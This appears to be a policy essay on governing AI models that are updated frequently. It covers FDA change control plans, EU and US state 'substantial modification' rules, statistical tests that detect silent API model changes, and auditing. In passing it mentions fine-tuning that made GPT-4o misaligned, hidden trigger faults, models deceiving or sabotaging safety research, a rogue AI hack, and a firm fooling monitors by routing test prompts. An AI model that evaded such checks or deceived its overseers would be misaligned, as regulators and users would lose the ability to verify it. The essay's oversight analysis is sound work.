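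Another rule keeps small changes from becoming the new baseline. FDA authorises many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless FDA has cleared the changed version in a new application. The European code is less clear on whether a version that passed by comparison can become the next reference.

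### What a plan can't include

Every change in a plan has to stay within the device's intended use. FDA also wants the plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Its 2024 draft guidance for all kinds of devices rules out a list of "any/all modifications that a manufacturer may possibly make", as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says plans should also leave out fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, and most changes that may need new clinical data.

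The FDA is willing to consider plans that let software update a device automatically, even continuously. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for such updates and discuss them with the agency first.

A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need a new application if the change is significant. If it makes the change without one, FDA can seize the product or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new application.

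### Fibresolve

Fibresolve, from Imvaria, analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Its output is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Imvaria applied for a change plan on 30 June 2025, and FDA cleared it 130 days later, on 7 November.

The clearance from FDA (2025) allows three kinds of change:

- a different model architecture
- new training data
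- extra inputs, such as the patient's age, sex and lung function, as long as the software still uses the scan

After each change, Imvaria has to run statistical tests in line with those for the original device. The new version must be at least "non-inferior", meaning it can be worse than the old one by no more than a margin chosen in advance, which for Imvaria is 10 percentage points.

The company has since developed a second version, which combines the original model with a new one that also uses age, sex and the amount of air a patient can breathe out. If any of this information is missing, the software falls back on the original model. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Imvaria staff, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients.

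| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it didn't flag | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passes because the low end of each interval is well above −10. The improvement is only three patients in each row, which could be due to chance.

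With a non-inferiority test, a developer releases an update only when it has good evidence that the update isn't much worse. A small test would hold back good updates, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one. If the developer instead blocks an update only when its score is significantly worse, a small test lets many bad updates through.

Ten points is a generous margin, since a version that flagged 31% of patients with the disease would miss about a quarter of those version 1 finds. However, Imvaria also tested version 2 against fixed minimums of 30% for the first row and 80% for the second, which limit how far performance could fall over a series of updates.

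The plan doesn't remove doubts about the original assessment. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had set the study's main goals. It also warned that results from scans dating from 2005 to 2018 might not hold for modern equipment, and it required a further study after release. Imvaria tested version 2 on the same scans. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, but argue that it is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every update. Reusing the scans is reasonable for one update, but the test would become less reliable if Imvaria used the same 300 patients to choose ten versions in a row.

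### Few devices have a plan

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study by Dabek and colleagues that identified 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a change plan. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and couldn't identify what was keeping manufacturers from using these plans. One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know its future changes well enough to design tests for them.

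The public often gets an incomplete account of these plans. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a plan for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the devices.

### The EU rule for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach in its rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, or because it is used in areas such as hiring, education or law enforcement. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the provider does this assessment itself, so it may be the only one to have approved a plan for changes in advance.

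Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification. It is a change to a system after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that has at least one of two effects:

- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A system that has been substantially modified legally counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

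*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes has to be. A provider might write only that it will retrain the system on new data, or it might set limits and tests as Imvaria did. The paper describes FDA's plan as the most developed model to follow.

### Where the EU rule is unclear

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, works through several difficult cases. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper.

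In one case, a retailer uses AI to rank job applicants. Its staff might retrain the system on the past year's applications, which may slightly shift the results for different demographic groups, or they might lower the score needed for the shortlist without changing any code. The vendor might also replace the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one. Whether any of these changes is a substantial modification depends partly on how broadly the provider wrote its first assessment. Providers therefore have a reason to write it broadly, and the EU does not yet have a counterpart to the FDA's preference for a few specific changes.

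The vendor would have a worse problem if it built the system on OpenAI's chat-latest, because it couldn't describe OpenAI's changes in advance. It could avoid this by using a dated snapshot and planning how to test each replacement.

A second case involves a hospital that uses several AI systems from different companies. The first rates how risky an operation is for each patient. Another uses the rating to advise on anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after surgery. Under a valid change plan, the first company recalibrates its system to be more accurate for elderly patients. The same rating now corresponds to a slightly different level of risk, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Testing the first system alone wouldn't reveal this. The same problem could arise at companies where AI agents from several developers pass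 work to each other.

CERRE also warns that an A/B test, in which a provider tries an updated version on some users of a live high-risk system, might legally count as releasing a modified system. The provider could then need a new conformity assessment before even a small trial. CERRE opposes limits so strict that they make products less safe, but it also wants the people in these trials to be protected.

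CERRE's main proposals are that the Commission publish clear criteria for what counts as a substantial modification, with examples of changes that do and don't, and that routine updates normally stay outside the rule. The criteria should cover the model, its tools and prompts, its safeguards, and the people who oversee it. To deal with drift, the Commission could require a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE notes that this would add to providers' work, but the check seems worth the extra work.

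### Guidelines and postponed deadlines

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They were due by 2 February. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, by Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), explains that they cover only classification and that guidance on providers' obligations will follow. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. In June, CERRE wrote that guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation.

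As of June 2026, the EU's lawmakers had also agreed to postpone the high-risk rules but had not formally adopted the delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. There is therefore little experience yet of how Article 43(4) works in practice.

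### A change plan for weekly post-training

To see whether the idea could work for a frontier model, suppose a developer has fully assessed a general assistant and wants to train it further every week. A plan with FDA's three parts might look like this, with all limits invented for the example.

**Permitted changes.** The developer may train the model on conversations and coding sessions from users who have agreed to this. It may reward only code that passes its tests, edits that users keep, and answers that trained graders judge to be honest. It may not train the model on laboratory instructions, working cyberattacks or a more capable model's answers. The base model, tools, effort settings and filters stay the same. Together, the updates may use at most 1% of the compute that went into the assessed version.

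**Tests.** Each week, the developer runs the combined update through these tests:

| What the developer measures | Assessed version | Limit for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that the model answers, in chat and as an agent | 1% | Below 2% |
| Hacking tasks that it completes | 40% | Below 45% |
| Answers that flatter the user | 5% | Below 7% |
| Ordinary coding tasks that it completes | 63% | Above 58%, and at most 5 points below the previous version |

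The developer has to be 95% confident that the new version is within each limit. For the hacking test, if the model completes a share s of n tasks, this means that

s + 1.645 × √(s(1 − s) ÷ n) < 45%.

With 500 tasks, the highest passing score is about 41%, and a version no better at hacking than the assessed one would fail by chance roughly a quarter of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the highest passing score rises to about 43%, and such a version would fail less than 1% of the time. At the price of Composer's benchmark tasks, 2,000 tasks would cost about $1,100 a week, which a frontier developer could afford.

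In the **impact assessment**, the developer explains how the permitted training could cause harm. For instance, a model that gets better at fixing bugs may also get better at exploiting them, and users may keep edits that contain hidden vulnerabilities. For each risk, the developer names the test that should detect it. The developer also considers the combined effects that six months of updates could have.

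The plan also needs stop conditions:

- If a version misses any limit, the developer keeps the current version and records the failure.
- If two versions in a row fail, it stops the training until it finds the cause.
- If a version fails the hacking test, the developer can release it only after a full assessment.
- If the rate of harmful answers in live use doubles, it returns users to the last good version the same day.
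- If anyone finds a dangerous ability or behaviour that the plan doesn't mention, the developer suspends the plan.
- After six months the plan expires, and the developer has to assess the current version in full.

In an ordinary week, the developer could release its update without seeking approval. Giving the model a new web browser would need separate approval, because the plan doesn't allow new tools. An inspector could check most of this from the developer's records. The regulator would also have agreed to the limits before the developer had a finished update it was eager to release.

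### Abilities nobody listed

The main objection is that general models, unlike medical devices, have no stated purpose. Fibresolve gives one of two answers about one disease, so it can make only two kinds of mistake, and Imvaria can count both in patients whose diagnosis is known. People use a general assistant for almost anything, and it can gain abilities that nobody thought to test. CERRE similarly argues that under EU law, a general-purpose system usually has no initial conformity assessment that defines its purpose, so there is no baseline for judging whether a change is substantial.

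The example plan has this weakness. It permits training on code, which could include insecure code like the examples that made GPT-4o misaligned. That model might well have passed all four tests in the table, since none of them uses the kind of open-ended questions that revealed the problem. The developer could now add a filter for insecure code, but only because researchers happened to discover the effect.

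It would help if experts or other AI models also spent a few hours each week on open-ended testing, looking for behaviour that isn't on the list. The six-month limit also means a missed change would eventually face a full assessment. Neither measure guarantees that someone will find the problem before users do, and a dangerous ability could do a lot of damage in six months.

The missing baseline is a smaller problem for the most advanced models because the full assessments under the European code give a baseline of risk, even though the models have no single purpose. A change plan would add a list of permitted updates, fixed tests and a regulator's approval.

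CERRE's recommendations for general-purpose systems mostly concern their legal status. CERRE wants guidance on when such a system becomes high-risk and who is responsible if an agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. Its proposal to check accumulated changes periodically would be easier to adapt to frontier models, since a developer can compare two versions of a model even if the model has no stated purpose. The drift limits that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested could serve as another stop condition.

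Approval would also have to be much faster. The FDA took 130 days to clear the plan for Fibresolve, while OpenAI has replaced chat-latest after as little as 27 days, so a plan for a single version could be out of date before the regulator approved it. A plan for a product line would last longer, but it would have to allow new base models, which are the updates most likely to bring abilities nobody listed.

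Change plans suit some of the software around a model better than the model itself. A filter that blocks requests about biological weapons has a clear purpose and, like Fibresolve, gives one of two answers. The developer can measure how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A regulator could approve weekly updates to such a filter under rules similar to FDA's, while still requiring full assessments of the model behind it.

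## US rules: duties tied to a new or "substantially modified" model

Under California's frontier AI law, each large developer decides for itself which changes make a model "substantially modified", and no regulator has to approve that decision. By contrast, the FDA has to approve a device manufacturer's list of permitted changes.

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It is the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts too, so updates alone can bring a model under the law. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

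### A report with each release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every report must state basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

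A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The statute requires disclosure but does not itself prescribe tests or a waiting period, so a developer can publish the report and release the model at the same time. But a large developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. If the developer commits in its framework to a full assessment before every major update, skipping one breaks the law.

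### No definition of "substantially modified"

SB 53 defines "deploy" and "frontier model" but not "substantially modified". Each large developer must instead describe in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two companies can therefore treat the same update differently and both comply with the law. Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report but don't need a framework, so they have no definition to follow.

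The phrase "substantially modified" fits retraining better than other changes. The law refers to a modified version of a model, so a developer could argue that giving a model a new system prompt or a web browser does not modify it. A company could include such changes in its own definition, but the act does not clearly require this.

No state agency is responsible for deciding what "substantially modified" means. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. Starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to three definitions, none of them for "substantially modified." The legislature or a court would probably have to clarify the term.

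OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official framework under SB 53, never uses the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage covers models subject to the EU AI Act. Under it, OpenAI will update a model's report if something has materially undermined the company's reasons for accepting the risk, for example if further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, including when it releases an updated model. OpenAI might argue that this passage defines "substantially modified", since the framework treats the European Model Report and the Californian transparency report as the same document. Even so, the explanation California asks for is hard to find.

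OpenAI's framework is also looser than the European code about when a provider can skip the six-month update. Under the code, a provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed. The framework requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed, and doesn't mention tendencies or tools.

### What developers did in 2026

Developers published cards for their big numbered releases, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Mythos 5.2, Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The definition of "substantially modified" matters for smaller updates. OpenAI replaced the model behind chat-latest four times between June and November, and outsiders cannot tell from its framework how many of those replacements were substantial modifications.

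The first public dispute under the law was about a different promise. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the February release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

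OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work alone for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the policy's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It admitted that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the original wording was clear. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

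A dispute over "substantially modified" could easily go the same way. The company writes the rule and, when accused of breaking it, explains what the rule meant. An explanation that first appears on release day deserves some suspicion, because by then the company knows which interpretation suits it.

The two companies also keep their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. A late Risk Report under Anthropic's voluntary policy would therefore probably not break SB 53 by itself, though a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could.

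California has since sued OpenAI over something that happened before any release. In August the state opened a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in late September it subpoenaed OpenAI (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). In its November lawsuit, the state accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)).

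*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The statute's definitions suggest why. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion doesn't normally count as a critical safety incident, unless the model also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The law also doesn't require a transparency report for a model in testing, because the model hasn't been deployed.

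### Summaries of internal risk

SB 53 also imposes a reporting duty that doesn't depend on a release. Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This partly answers the objection that a check at release comes too late for models employees already use.

A company can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing. The state would have some basis for objecting that a yearly summary is not "reasonable", but the act sets no maximum interval. The duty also covers "any assessment" the company has made, so how much the office learns depends on how often the company's framework calls for assessments. OpenAI's framework applies its risk assessment to internal models only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model gets around oversight.

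For a model updated weekly, one quarterly summary would cover 13 versions. The summaries are a reasonable way to follow a trend if the company compares the latest version with the one in the previous summary, but they would not help anyone stop a dangerous version in its second week of use. They are also confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't compare them with a company's public claims, as they can with Anthropic's Risk Reports.

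### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally didn't require a transparency report. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that lawmakers added a requirement that mirrors California's, including its trigger. They also copied California's requirement that a large developer describe how it decides when a model is substantially modified, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

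A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations to implement the act (IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). It could clarify the phrase by publishing examples or setting a minimum standard for companies' definitions.

The office would have less influence over scaffolds built by customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. Such a customer therefore does not have to file a report if its scaffold makes a model much better at hacking.

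Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, uses the same trigger. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
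| Public report | For a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, assess its internal controls and identify material deviations (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). Developers must give auditors the unredacted material they reasonably need. The auditor can have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*).

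This could fill a gap in California's system. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. These are unlikely to reveal an update that a company wrongly classified as minor, but an auditor with access to the test results could. However, the auditor checks compliance, so a developer with a very narrow definition of "substantially modified" could pass every year while reporting almost nothing.

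### Thirty days for the federal government

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models for a check before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that access can last up to 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners". Government access can therefore end well before the public release.

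The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* nevertheless predicts that participation will be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks reputational damage and scrutiny from security agencies. It also reports that the government earlier considered a 90-day window.

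Little is public about how the rules treat model updates. According to Pillsbury, the order lets developers ask whether "models under development" qualify. Law firms' summaries mention no rule for modified versions of a model already on the market. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Suppose the window did apply to every update. A developer submits a new version each Monday, and the government uses the full 30 days. The version from 5 October 2026 could go out on 4 November. By then the developer would have submitted four more, so the government would be testing five versions of one product at once. Six developers with one such product each would keep about

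6 × 30 ÷ 7 ≈ 26 versions

under review. Users would still get an update every week, but it would always be a month old. Repairs would be a month old too, so the framework would need an exception for urgent fixes.

The developer could instead submit one version a month and keep the others internal, but customers would then get updates monthly instead of weekly. That might be acceptable for a model with dangerous hacking skills. However, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that even the basic window could delay customers' access to new capabilities.

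A more practical rule would reserve the window for updates that make a model much better at hacking. The order's threshold can't identify these updates by itself. Once a model is above the threshold, all its later versions probably are too, including those that only change its tone. If a model is just below the threshold, any weekly update might push it over, and the developer can't easily check because the tests are classified. The government could let developers run an unclassified substitute test every week and submit a version only when it scores a set amount higher than the last version reviewed.

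### A vague standard or a number

With a fixed threshold, the developer knows before an update whether it will have to stop, and an inspector can later check the decision against a test score. But a threshold covers only one measure, and companies may change their behaviour to stay below it. If a report were due for any update that used more than 1% of the original training compute, a developer could split a 1.8% update in two. Counting all compute since the last report would prevent this, but it still wouldn't catch a small fine-tuning run like the one that made GPT-4o misaligned.

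Numerical thresholds also go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that better methods could let companies train more capable and riskier models below California's 10²⁶ threshold. The EU's one-third rule for modifications has a similar weakness.

Under a vague standard, a court can consider the combined effect of 50 small updates, or a danger nobody foresaw when the law was written. There is also a case for leaving the details to developers while the science is young. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 on the grounds that companies have much of the expertise and that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules. In return, the government has to be able to verify what companies claim. Anthropic also favours flexible standards, and its proposal for a federal law would have developers update system cards "if models are substantially modified".

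SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their own definitions vague. A large developer that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises a report after a five-point rise in a hacking score, the Attorney General can prove a breach from one table of results. A company that promises a report after "meaningful" changes can argue about the word, as OpenAI did about its safeguards, so a cautious lawyer would choose the vaguer wording. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the rule covers, although the total could grow if a court counted each unreported update as a separate violation.

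New York's office could change this incentive by requiring every framework to include numerical limits on how much a model can change before it counts as substantially modified. Each company would choose its own limits for hacking, biology and refusals, and measure changes from the last version that had a public report. A general clause would cover other material changes, such as a new tool. Companies could still set generous limits, but they would have to publish them, so customers and regulators could compare them.

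## Outside checks: detecting silent changes and auditing the release process

A published limit on how far a model may change is useful only if someone outside the company can tell when the model has changed. Outsiders can test the product for changes or inspect the process the company uses to make them.

### What a dated name leaves open

A developer that sells a dated snapshot signals that the model behind the name will stay the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that regulators also rely on this, because they assess a model once and assume the company keeps serving it.

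A company can rewrite its prompt, relax a filter or replace its serving software without changing the date in the model's name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this configuration drift. One of its examples is a company that changes how it routes requests for some users, or at certain times of day. Users also have to trust that the weights are the same, because a cloud company can save money by quantizing a model (storing its weights less precisely) and keep selling it under the same name.

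### Comparing two sets of answers

A language model's output is partly random, so two different answers to the same question don't prove that the model has changed. An auditor has to collect many answers at two different times and test whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early test of this kind. They asked a model to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages and collected 250 answers, an average of 10 per passage. They did the same with a reference version, then counted the positions where two answers to the same prompt had the same token.

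Suppose that two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. (These numbers are invented.) The test statistic is

12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the statistic would be close to zero. To see how large the statistic can get by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates it, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the model or something around it has changed.

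The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, so it would typically miss about one such change in four. It also detected fine-tuning on code more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even though the test passages were unrelated to code. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, and compared them with the Llama weights Meta had published. The audits cost less than $1 each and found that 11 endpoints gave significantly different answers.

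### A test with 15 requests

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper version of the test that uses better prompts. At a setting called temperature zero, a model always picks the token with the highest score, so a prompt normally gets the same first token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are nearly tied for the highest score, and tiny variations in the calculation decide which one appears. A small change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

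The auditor finds such prompts by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The method uses five of them. The auditor first collects 50 answers to each as a reference. Each later check needs only three more answers per prompt, or 15 in total.

So few answers can be enough because of how the chances multiply. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers in a row are all the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. For an unchanged model, the probability that this happens on all five prompts is

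(1/4)⁵ ≈ 0.1%.

If an update has broken all five ties, it happens every time.

Real ties are less even, and some changes break only a few of them. In tests on nine small open-weight models, the method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at the prices of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. An improved version of the 2024 test did slightly worse and would cost $67 a year.

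The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints every day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of these changes in its changelog. The company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights.

These were mostly cheap models. The method requires observing the first token a model produces, which is impossible if the model reasons first and the company hides the reasoning. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) excluded endpoints with compulsory hidden reasoning for a similar reason, along with some flagship chat models that seemed to use hidden reasoning.

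Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. They asked each model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit took 250 requests. For the four models whose costs they analysed, it cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. However, these audits only tested whether a reseller had swapped one model for another. A weekly update is a much smaller change, so the accuracy would probably be lower.

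### What an alarm means

A detected change may be harmless. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours. In December 2025 it raised an alarm about a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, even minor configuration changes could set off an alarm for some models.

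Outsiders who detect a possible change to a model often can't find out what happened. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, using the probabilities that some companies report for each token. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four companies about earlier alarms. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. A regulator that could demand an answer would learn more from the same alarm.

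Frequent checks also need a strict threshold. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year for each endpoint (8,760 × 0.05). Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by flagging only very large jumps, which meant they missed smaller ones.

A check that raises no alarm is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A few prompts about colours or Wikipedia passages can't reveal a fault that appears only after a trigger phrase, like the one in the insecure-code experiment. They could also miss a weaker filter for questions about biology. Some faults affect too few requests for a small check to catch reliably. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a check with 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of encountering it. A company could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

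A product updated weekly will normally trigger an alarm every week. The test becomes useful when the auditor compares the alarms with the developer's changelog, since a change with no matching entry needs an explanation. Even this would be difficult with Composer's five-hour loop, because almost every check would find a new model.

### Proof that a given model is running

A developer could instead prove which weights it is using. The most practical way relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Nvidia's current AI chips support this process, called attestation.

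The developer doesn't have to reveal the weights. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the developer publishes the code of the server that runs the model. The server calculates a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the signed report. Anyone who has checked the code can then trust the fingerprint. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also covers the system prompt, and saves time by fingerprinting the weights only once, at startup.

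An earlier proposal, *Attestable Audits* (2025), links the fingerprint to a test result and then to each answer a user receives. A developer with weekly updates could run its light evaluation inside the protected environment and publish each new fingerprint with its scores. Users could then check that the model answering them had passed, although the proof would be no better than the tests.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the protection slows an 8-billion-weight Llama model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-weight one by almost nothing. A bigger obstacle than speed is that the technology mainly protects against attacks by software, whereas a developer that wanted to cheat might own the machines. Frontier developers would also have to publish their server code or let an auditor inspect every new version.

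Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this reliance on hardware. The developer attaches a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the answer, without revealing the weights. Such a proof is quick to check but slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a proving time of 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B, a small, old model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights, and a company that keeps its model secret might refuse to allow that. In November 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still described producing proofs as the bottleneck, so zero-knowledge proofs are not yet practical for a product like ChatGPT.

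### Auditing the company

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a company's whole approach to safety and security, including internal models, computing hardware and how people make decisions. An audit of one product could miss a riskier version elsewhere in the company. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Expected to be feasible (as of January 2026) |
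|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through the API, and some internal information | Already |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Internal safety documents, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years | All models and their weights, detailed logs, internal messages about safety, anything else of concern | Possibly early 2027 |
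| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all systems, with unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at the first two levels can find mistakes but are less likely to uncover deliberate deception. At the second level, auditors would also develop statistical signatures to confirm that customers get the same model the auditors examined.

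Frequent updates can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days, so under the proposal each report would list its assumptions and lapse automatically if an important one stopped being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as safety culture periodically, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in configuration.

### A year of weekly releases

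At the second level, auditors would read release checklists and decision records, repeat some of the company's tests, and ask staff whether they follow the written policy. For a product with weekly updates, they could start with the change log and check that each version in use has an entry and a test result.

Software can do this for all 52 releases in a year, which is better than checking a sample. If the developer had skipped a test on five releases, an auditor who picked 12 at random would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the developer had skipped it on only one, the chance would be 23%.

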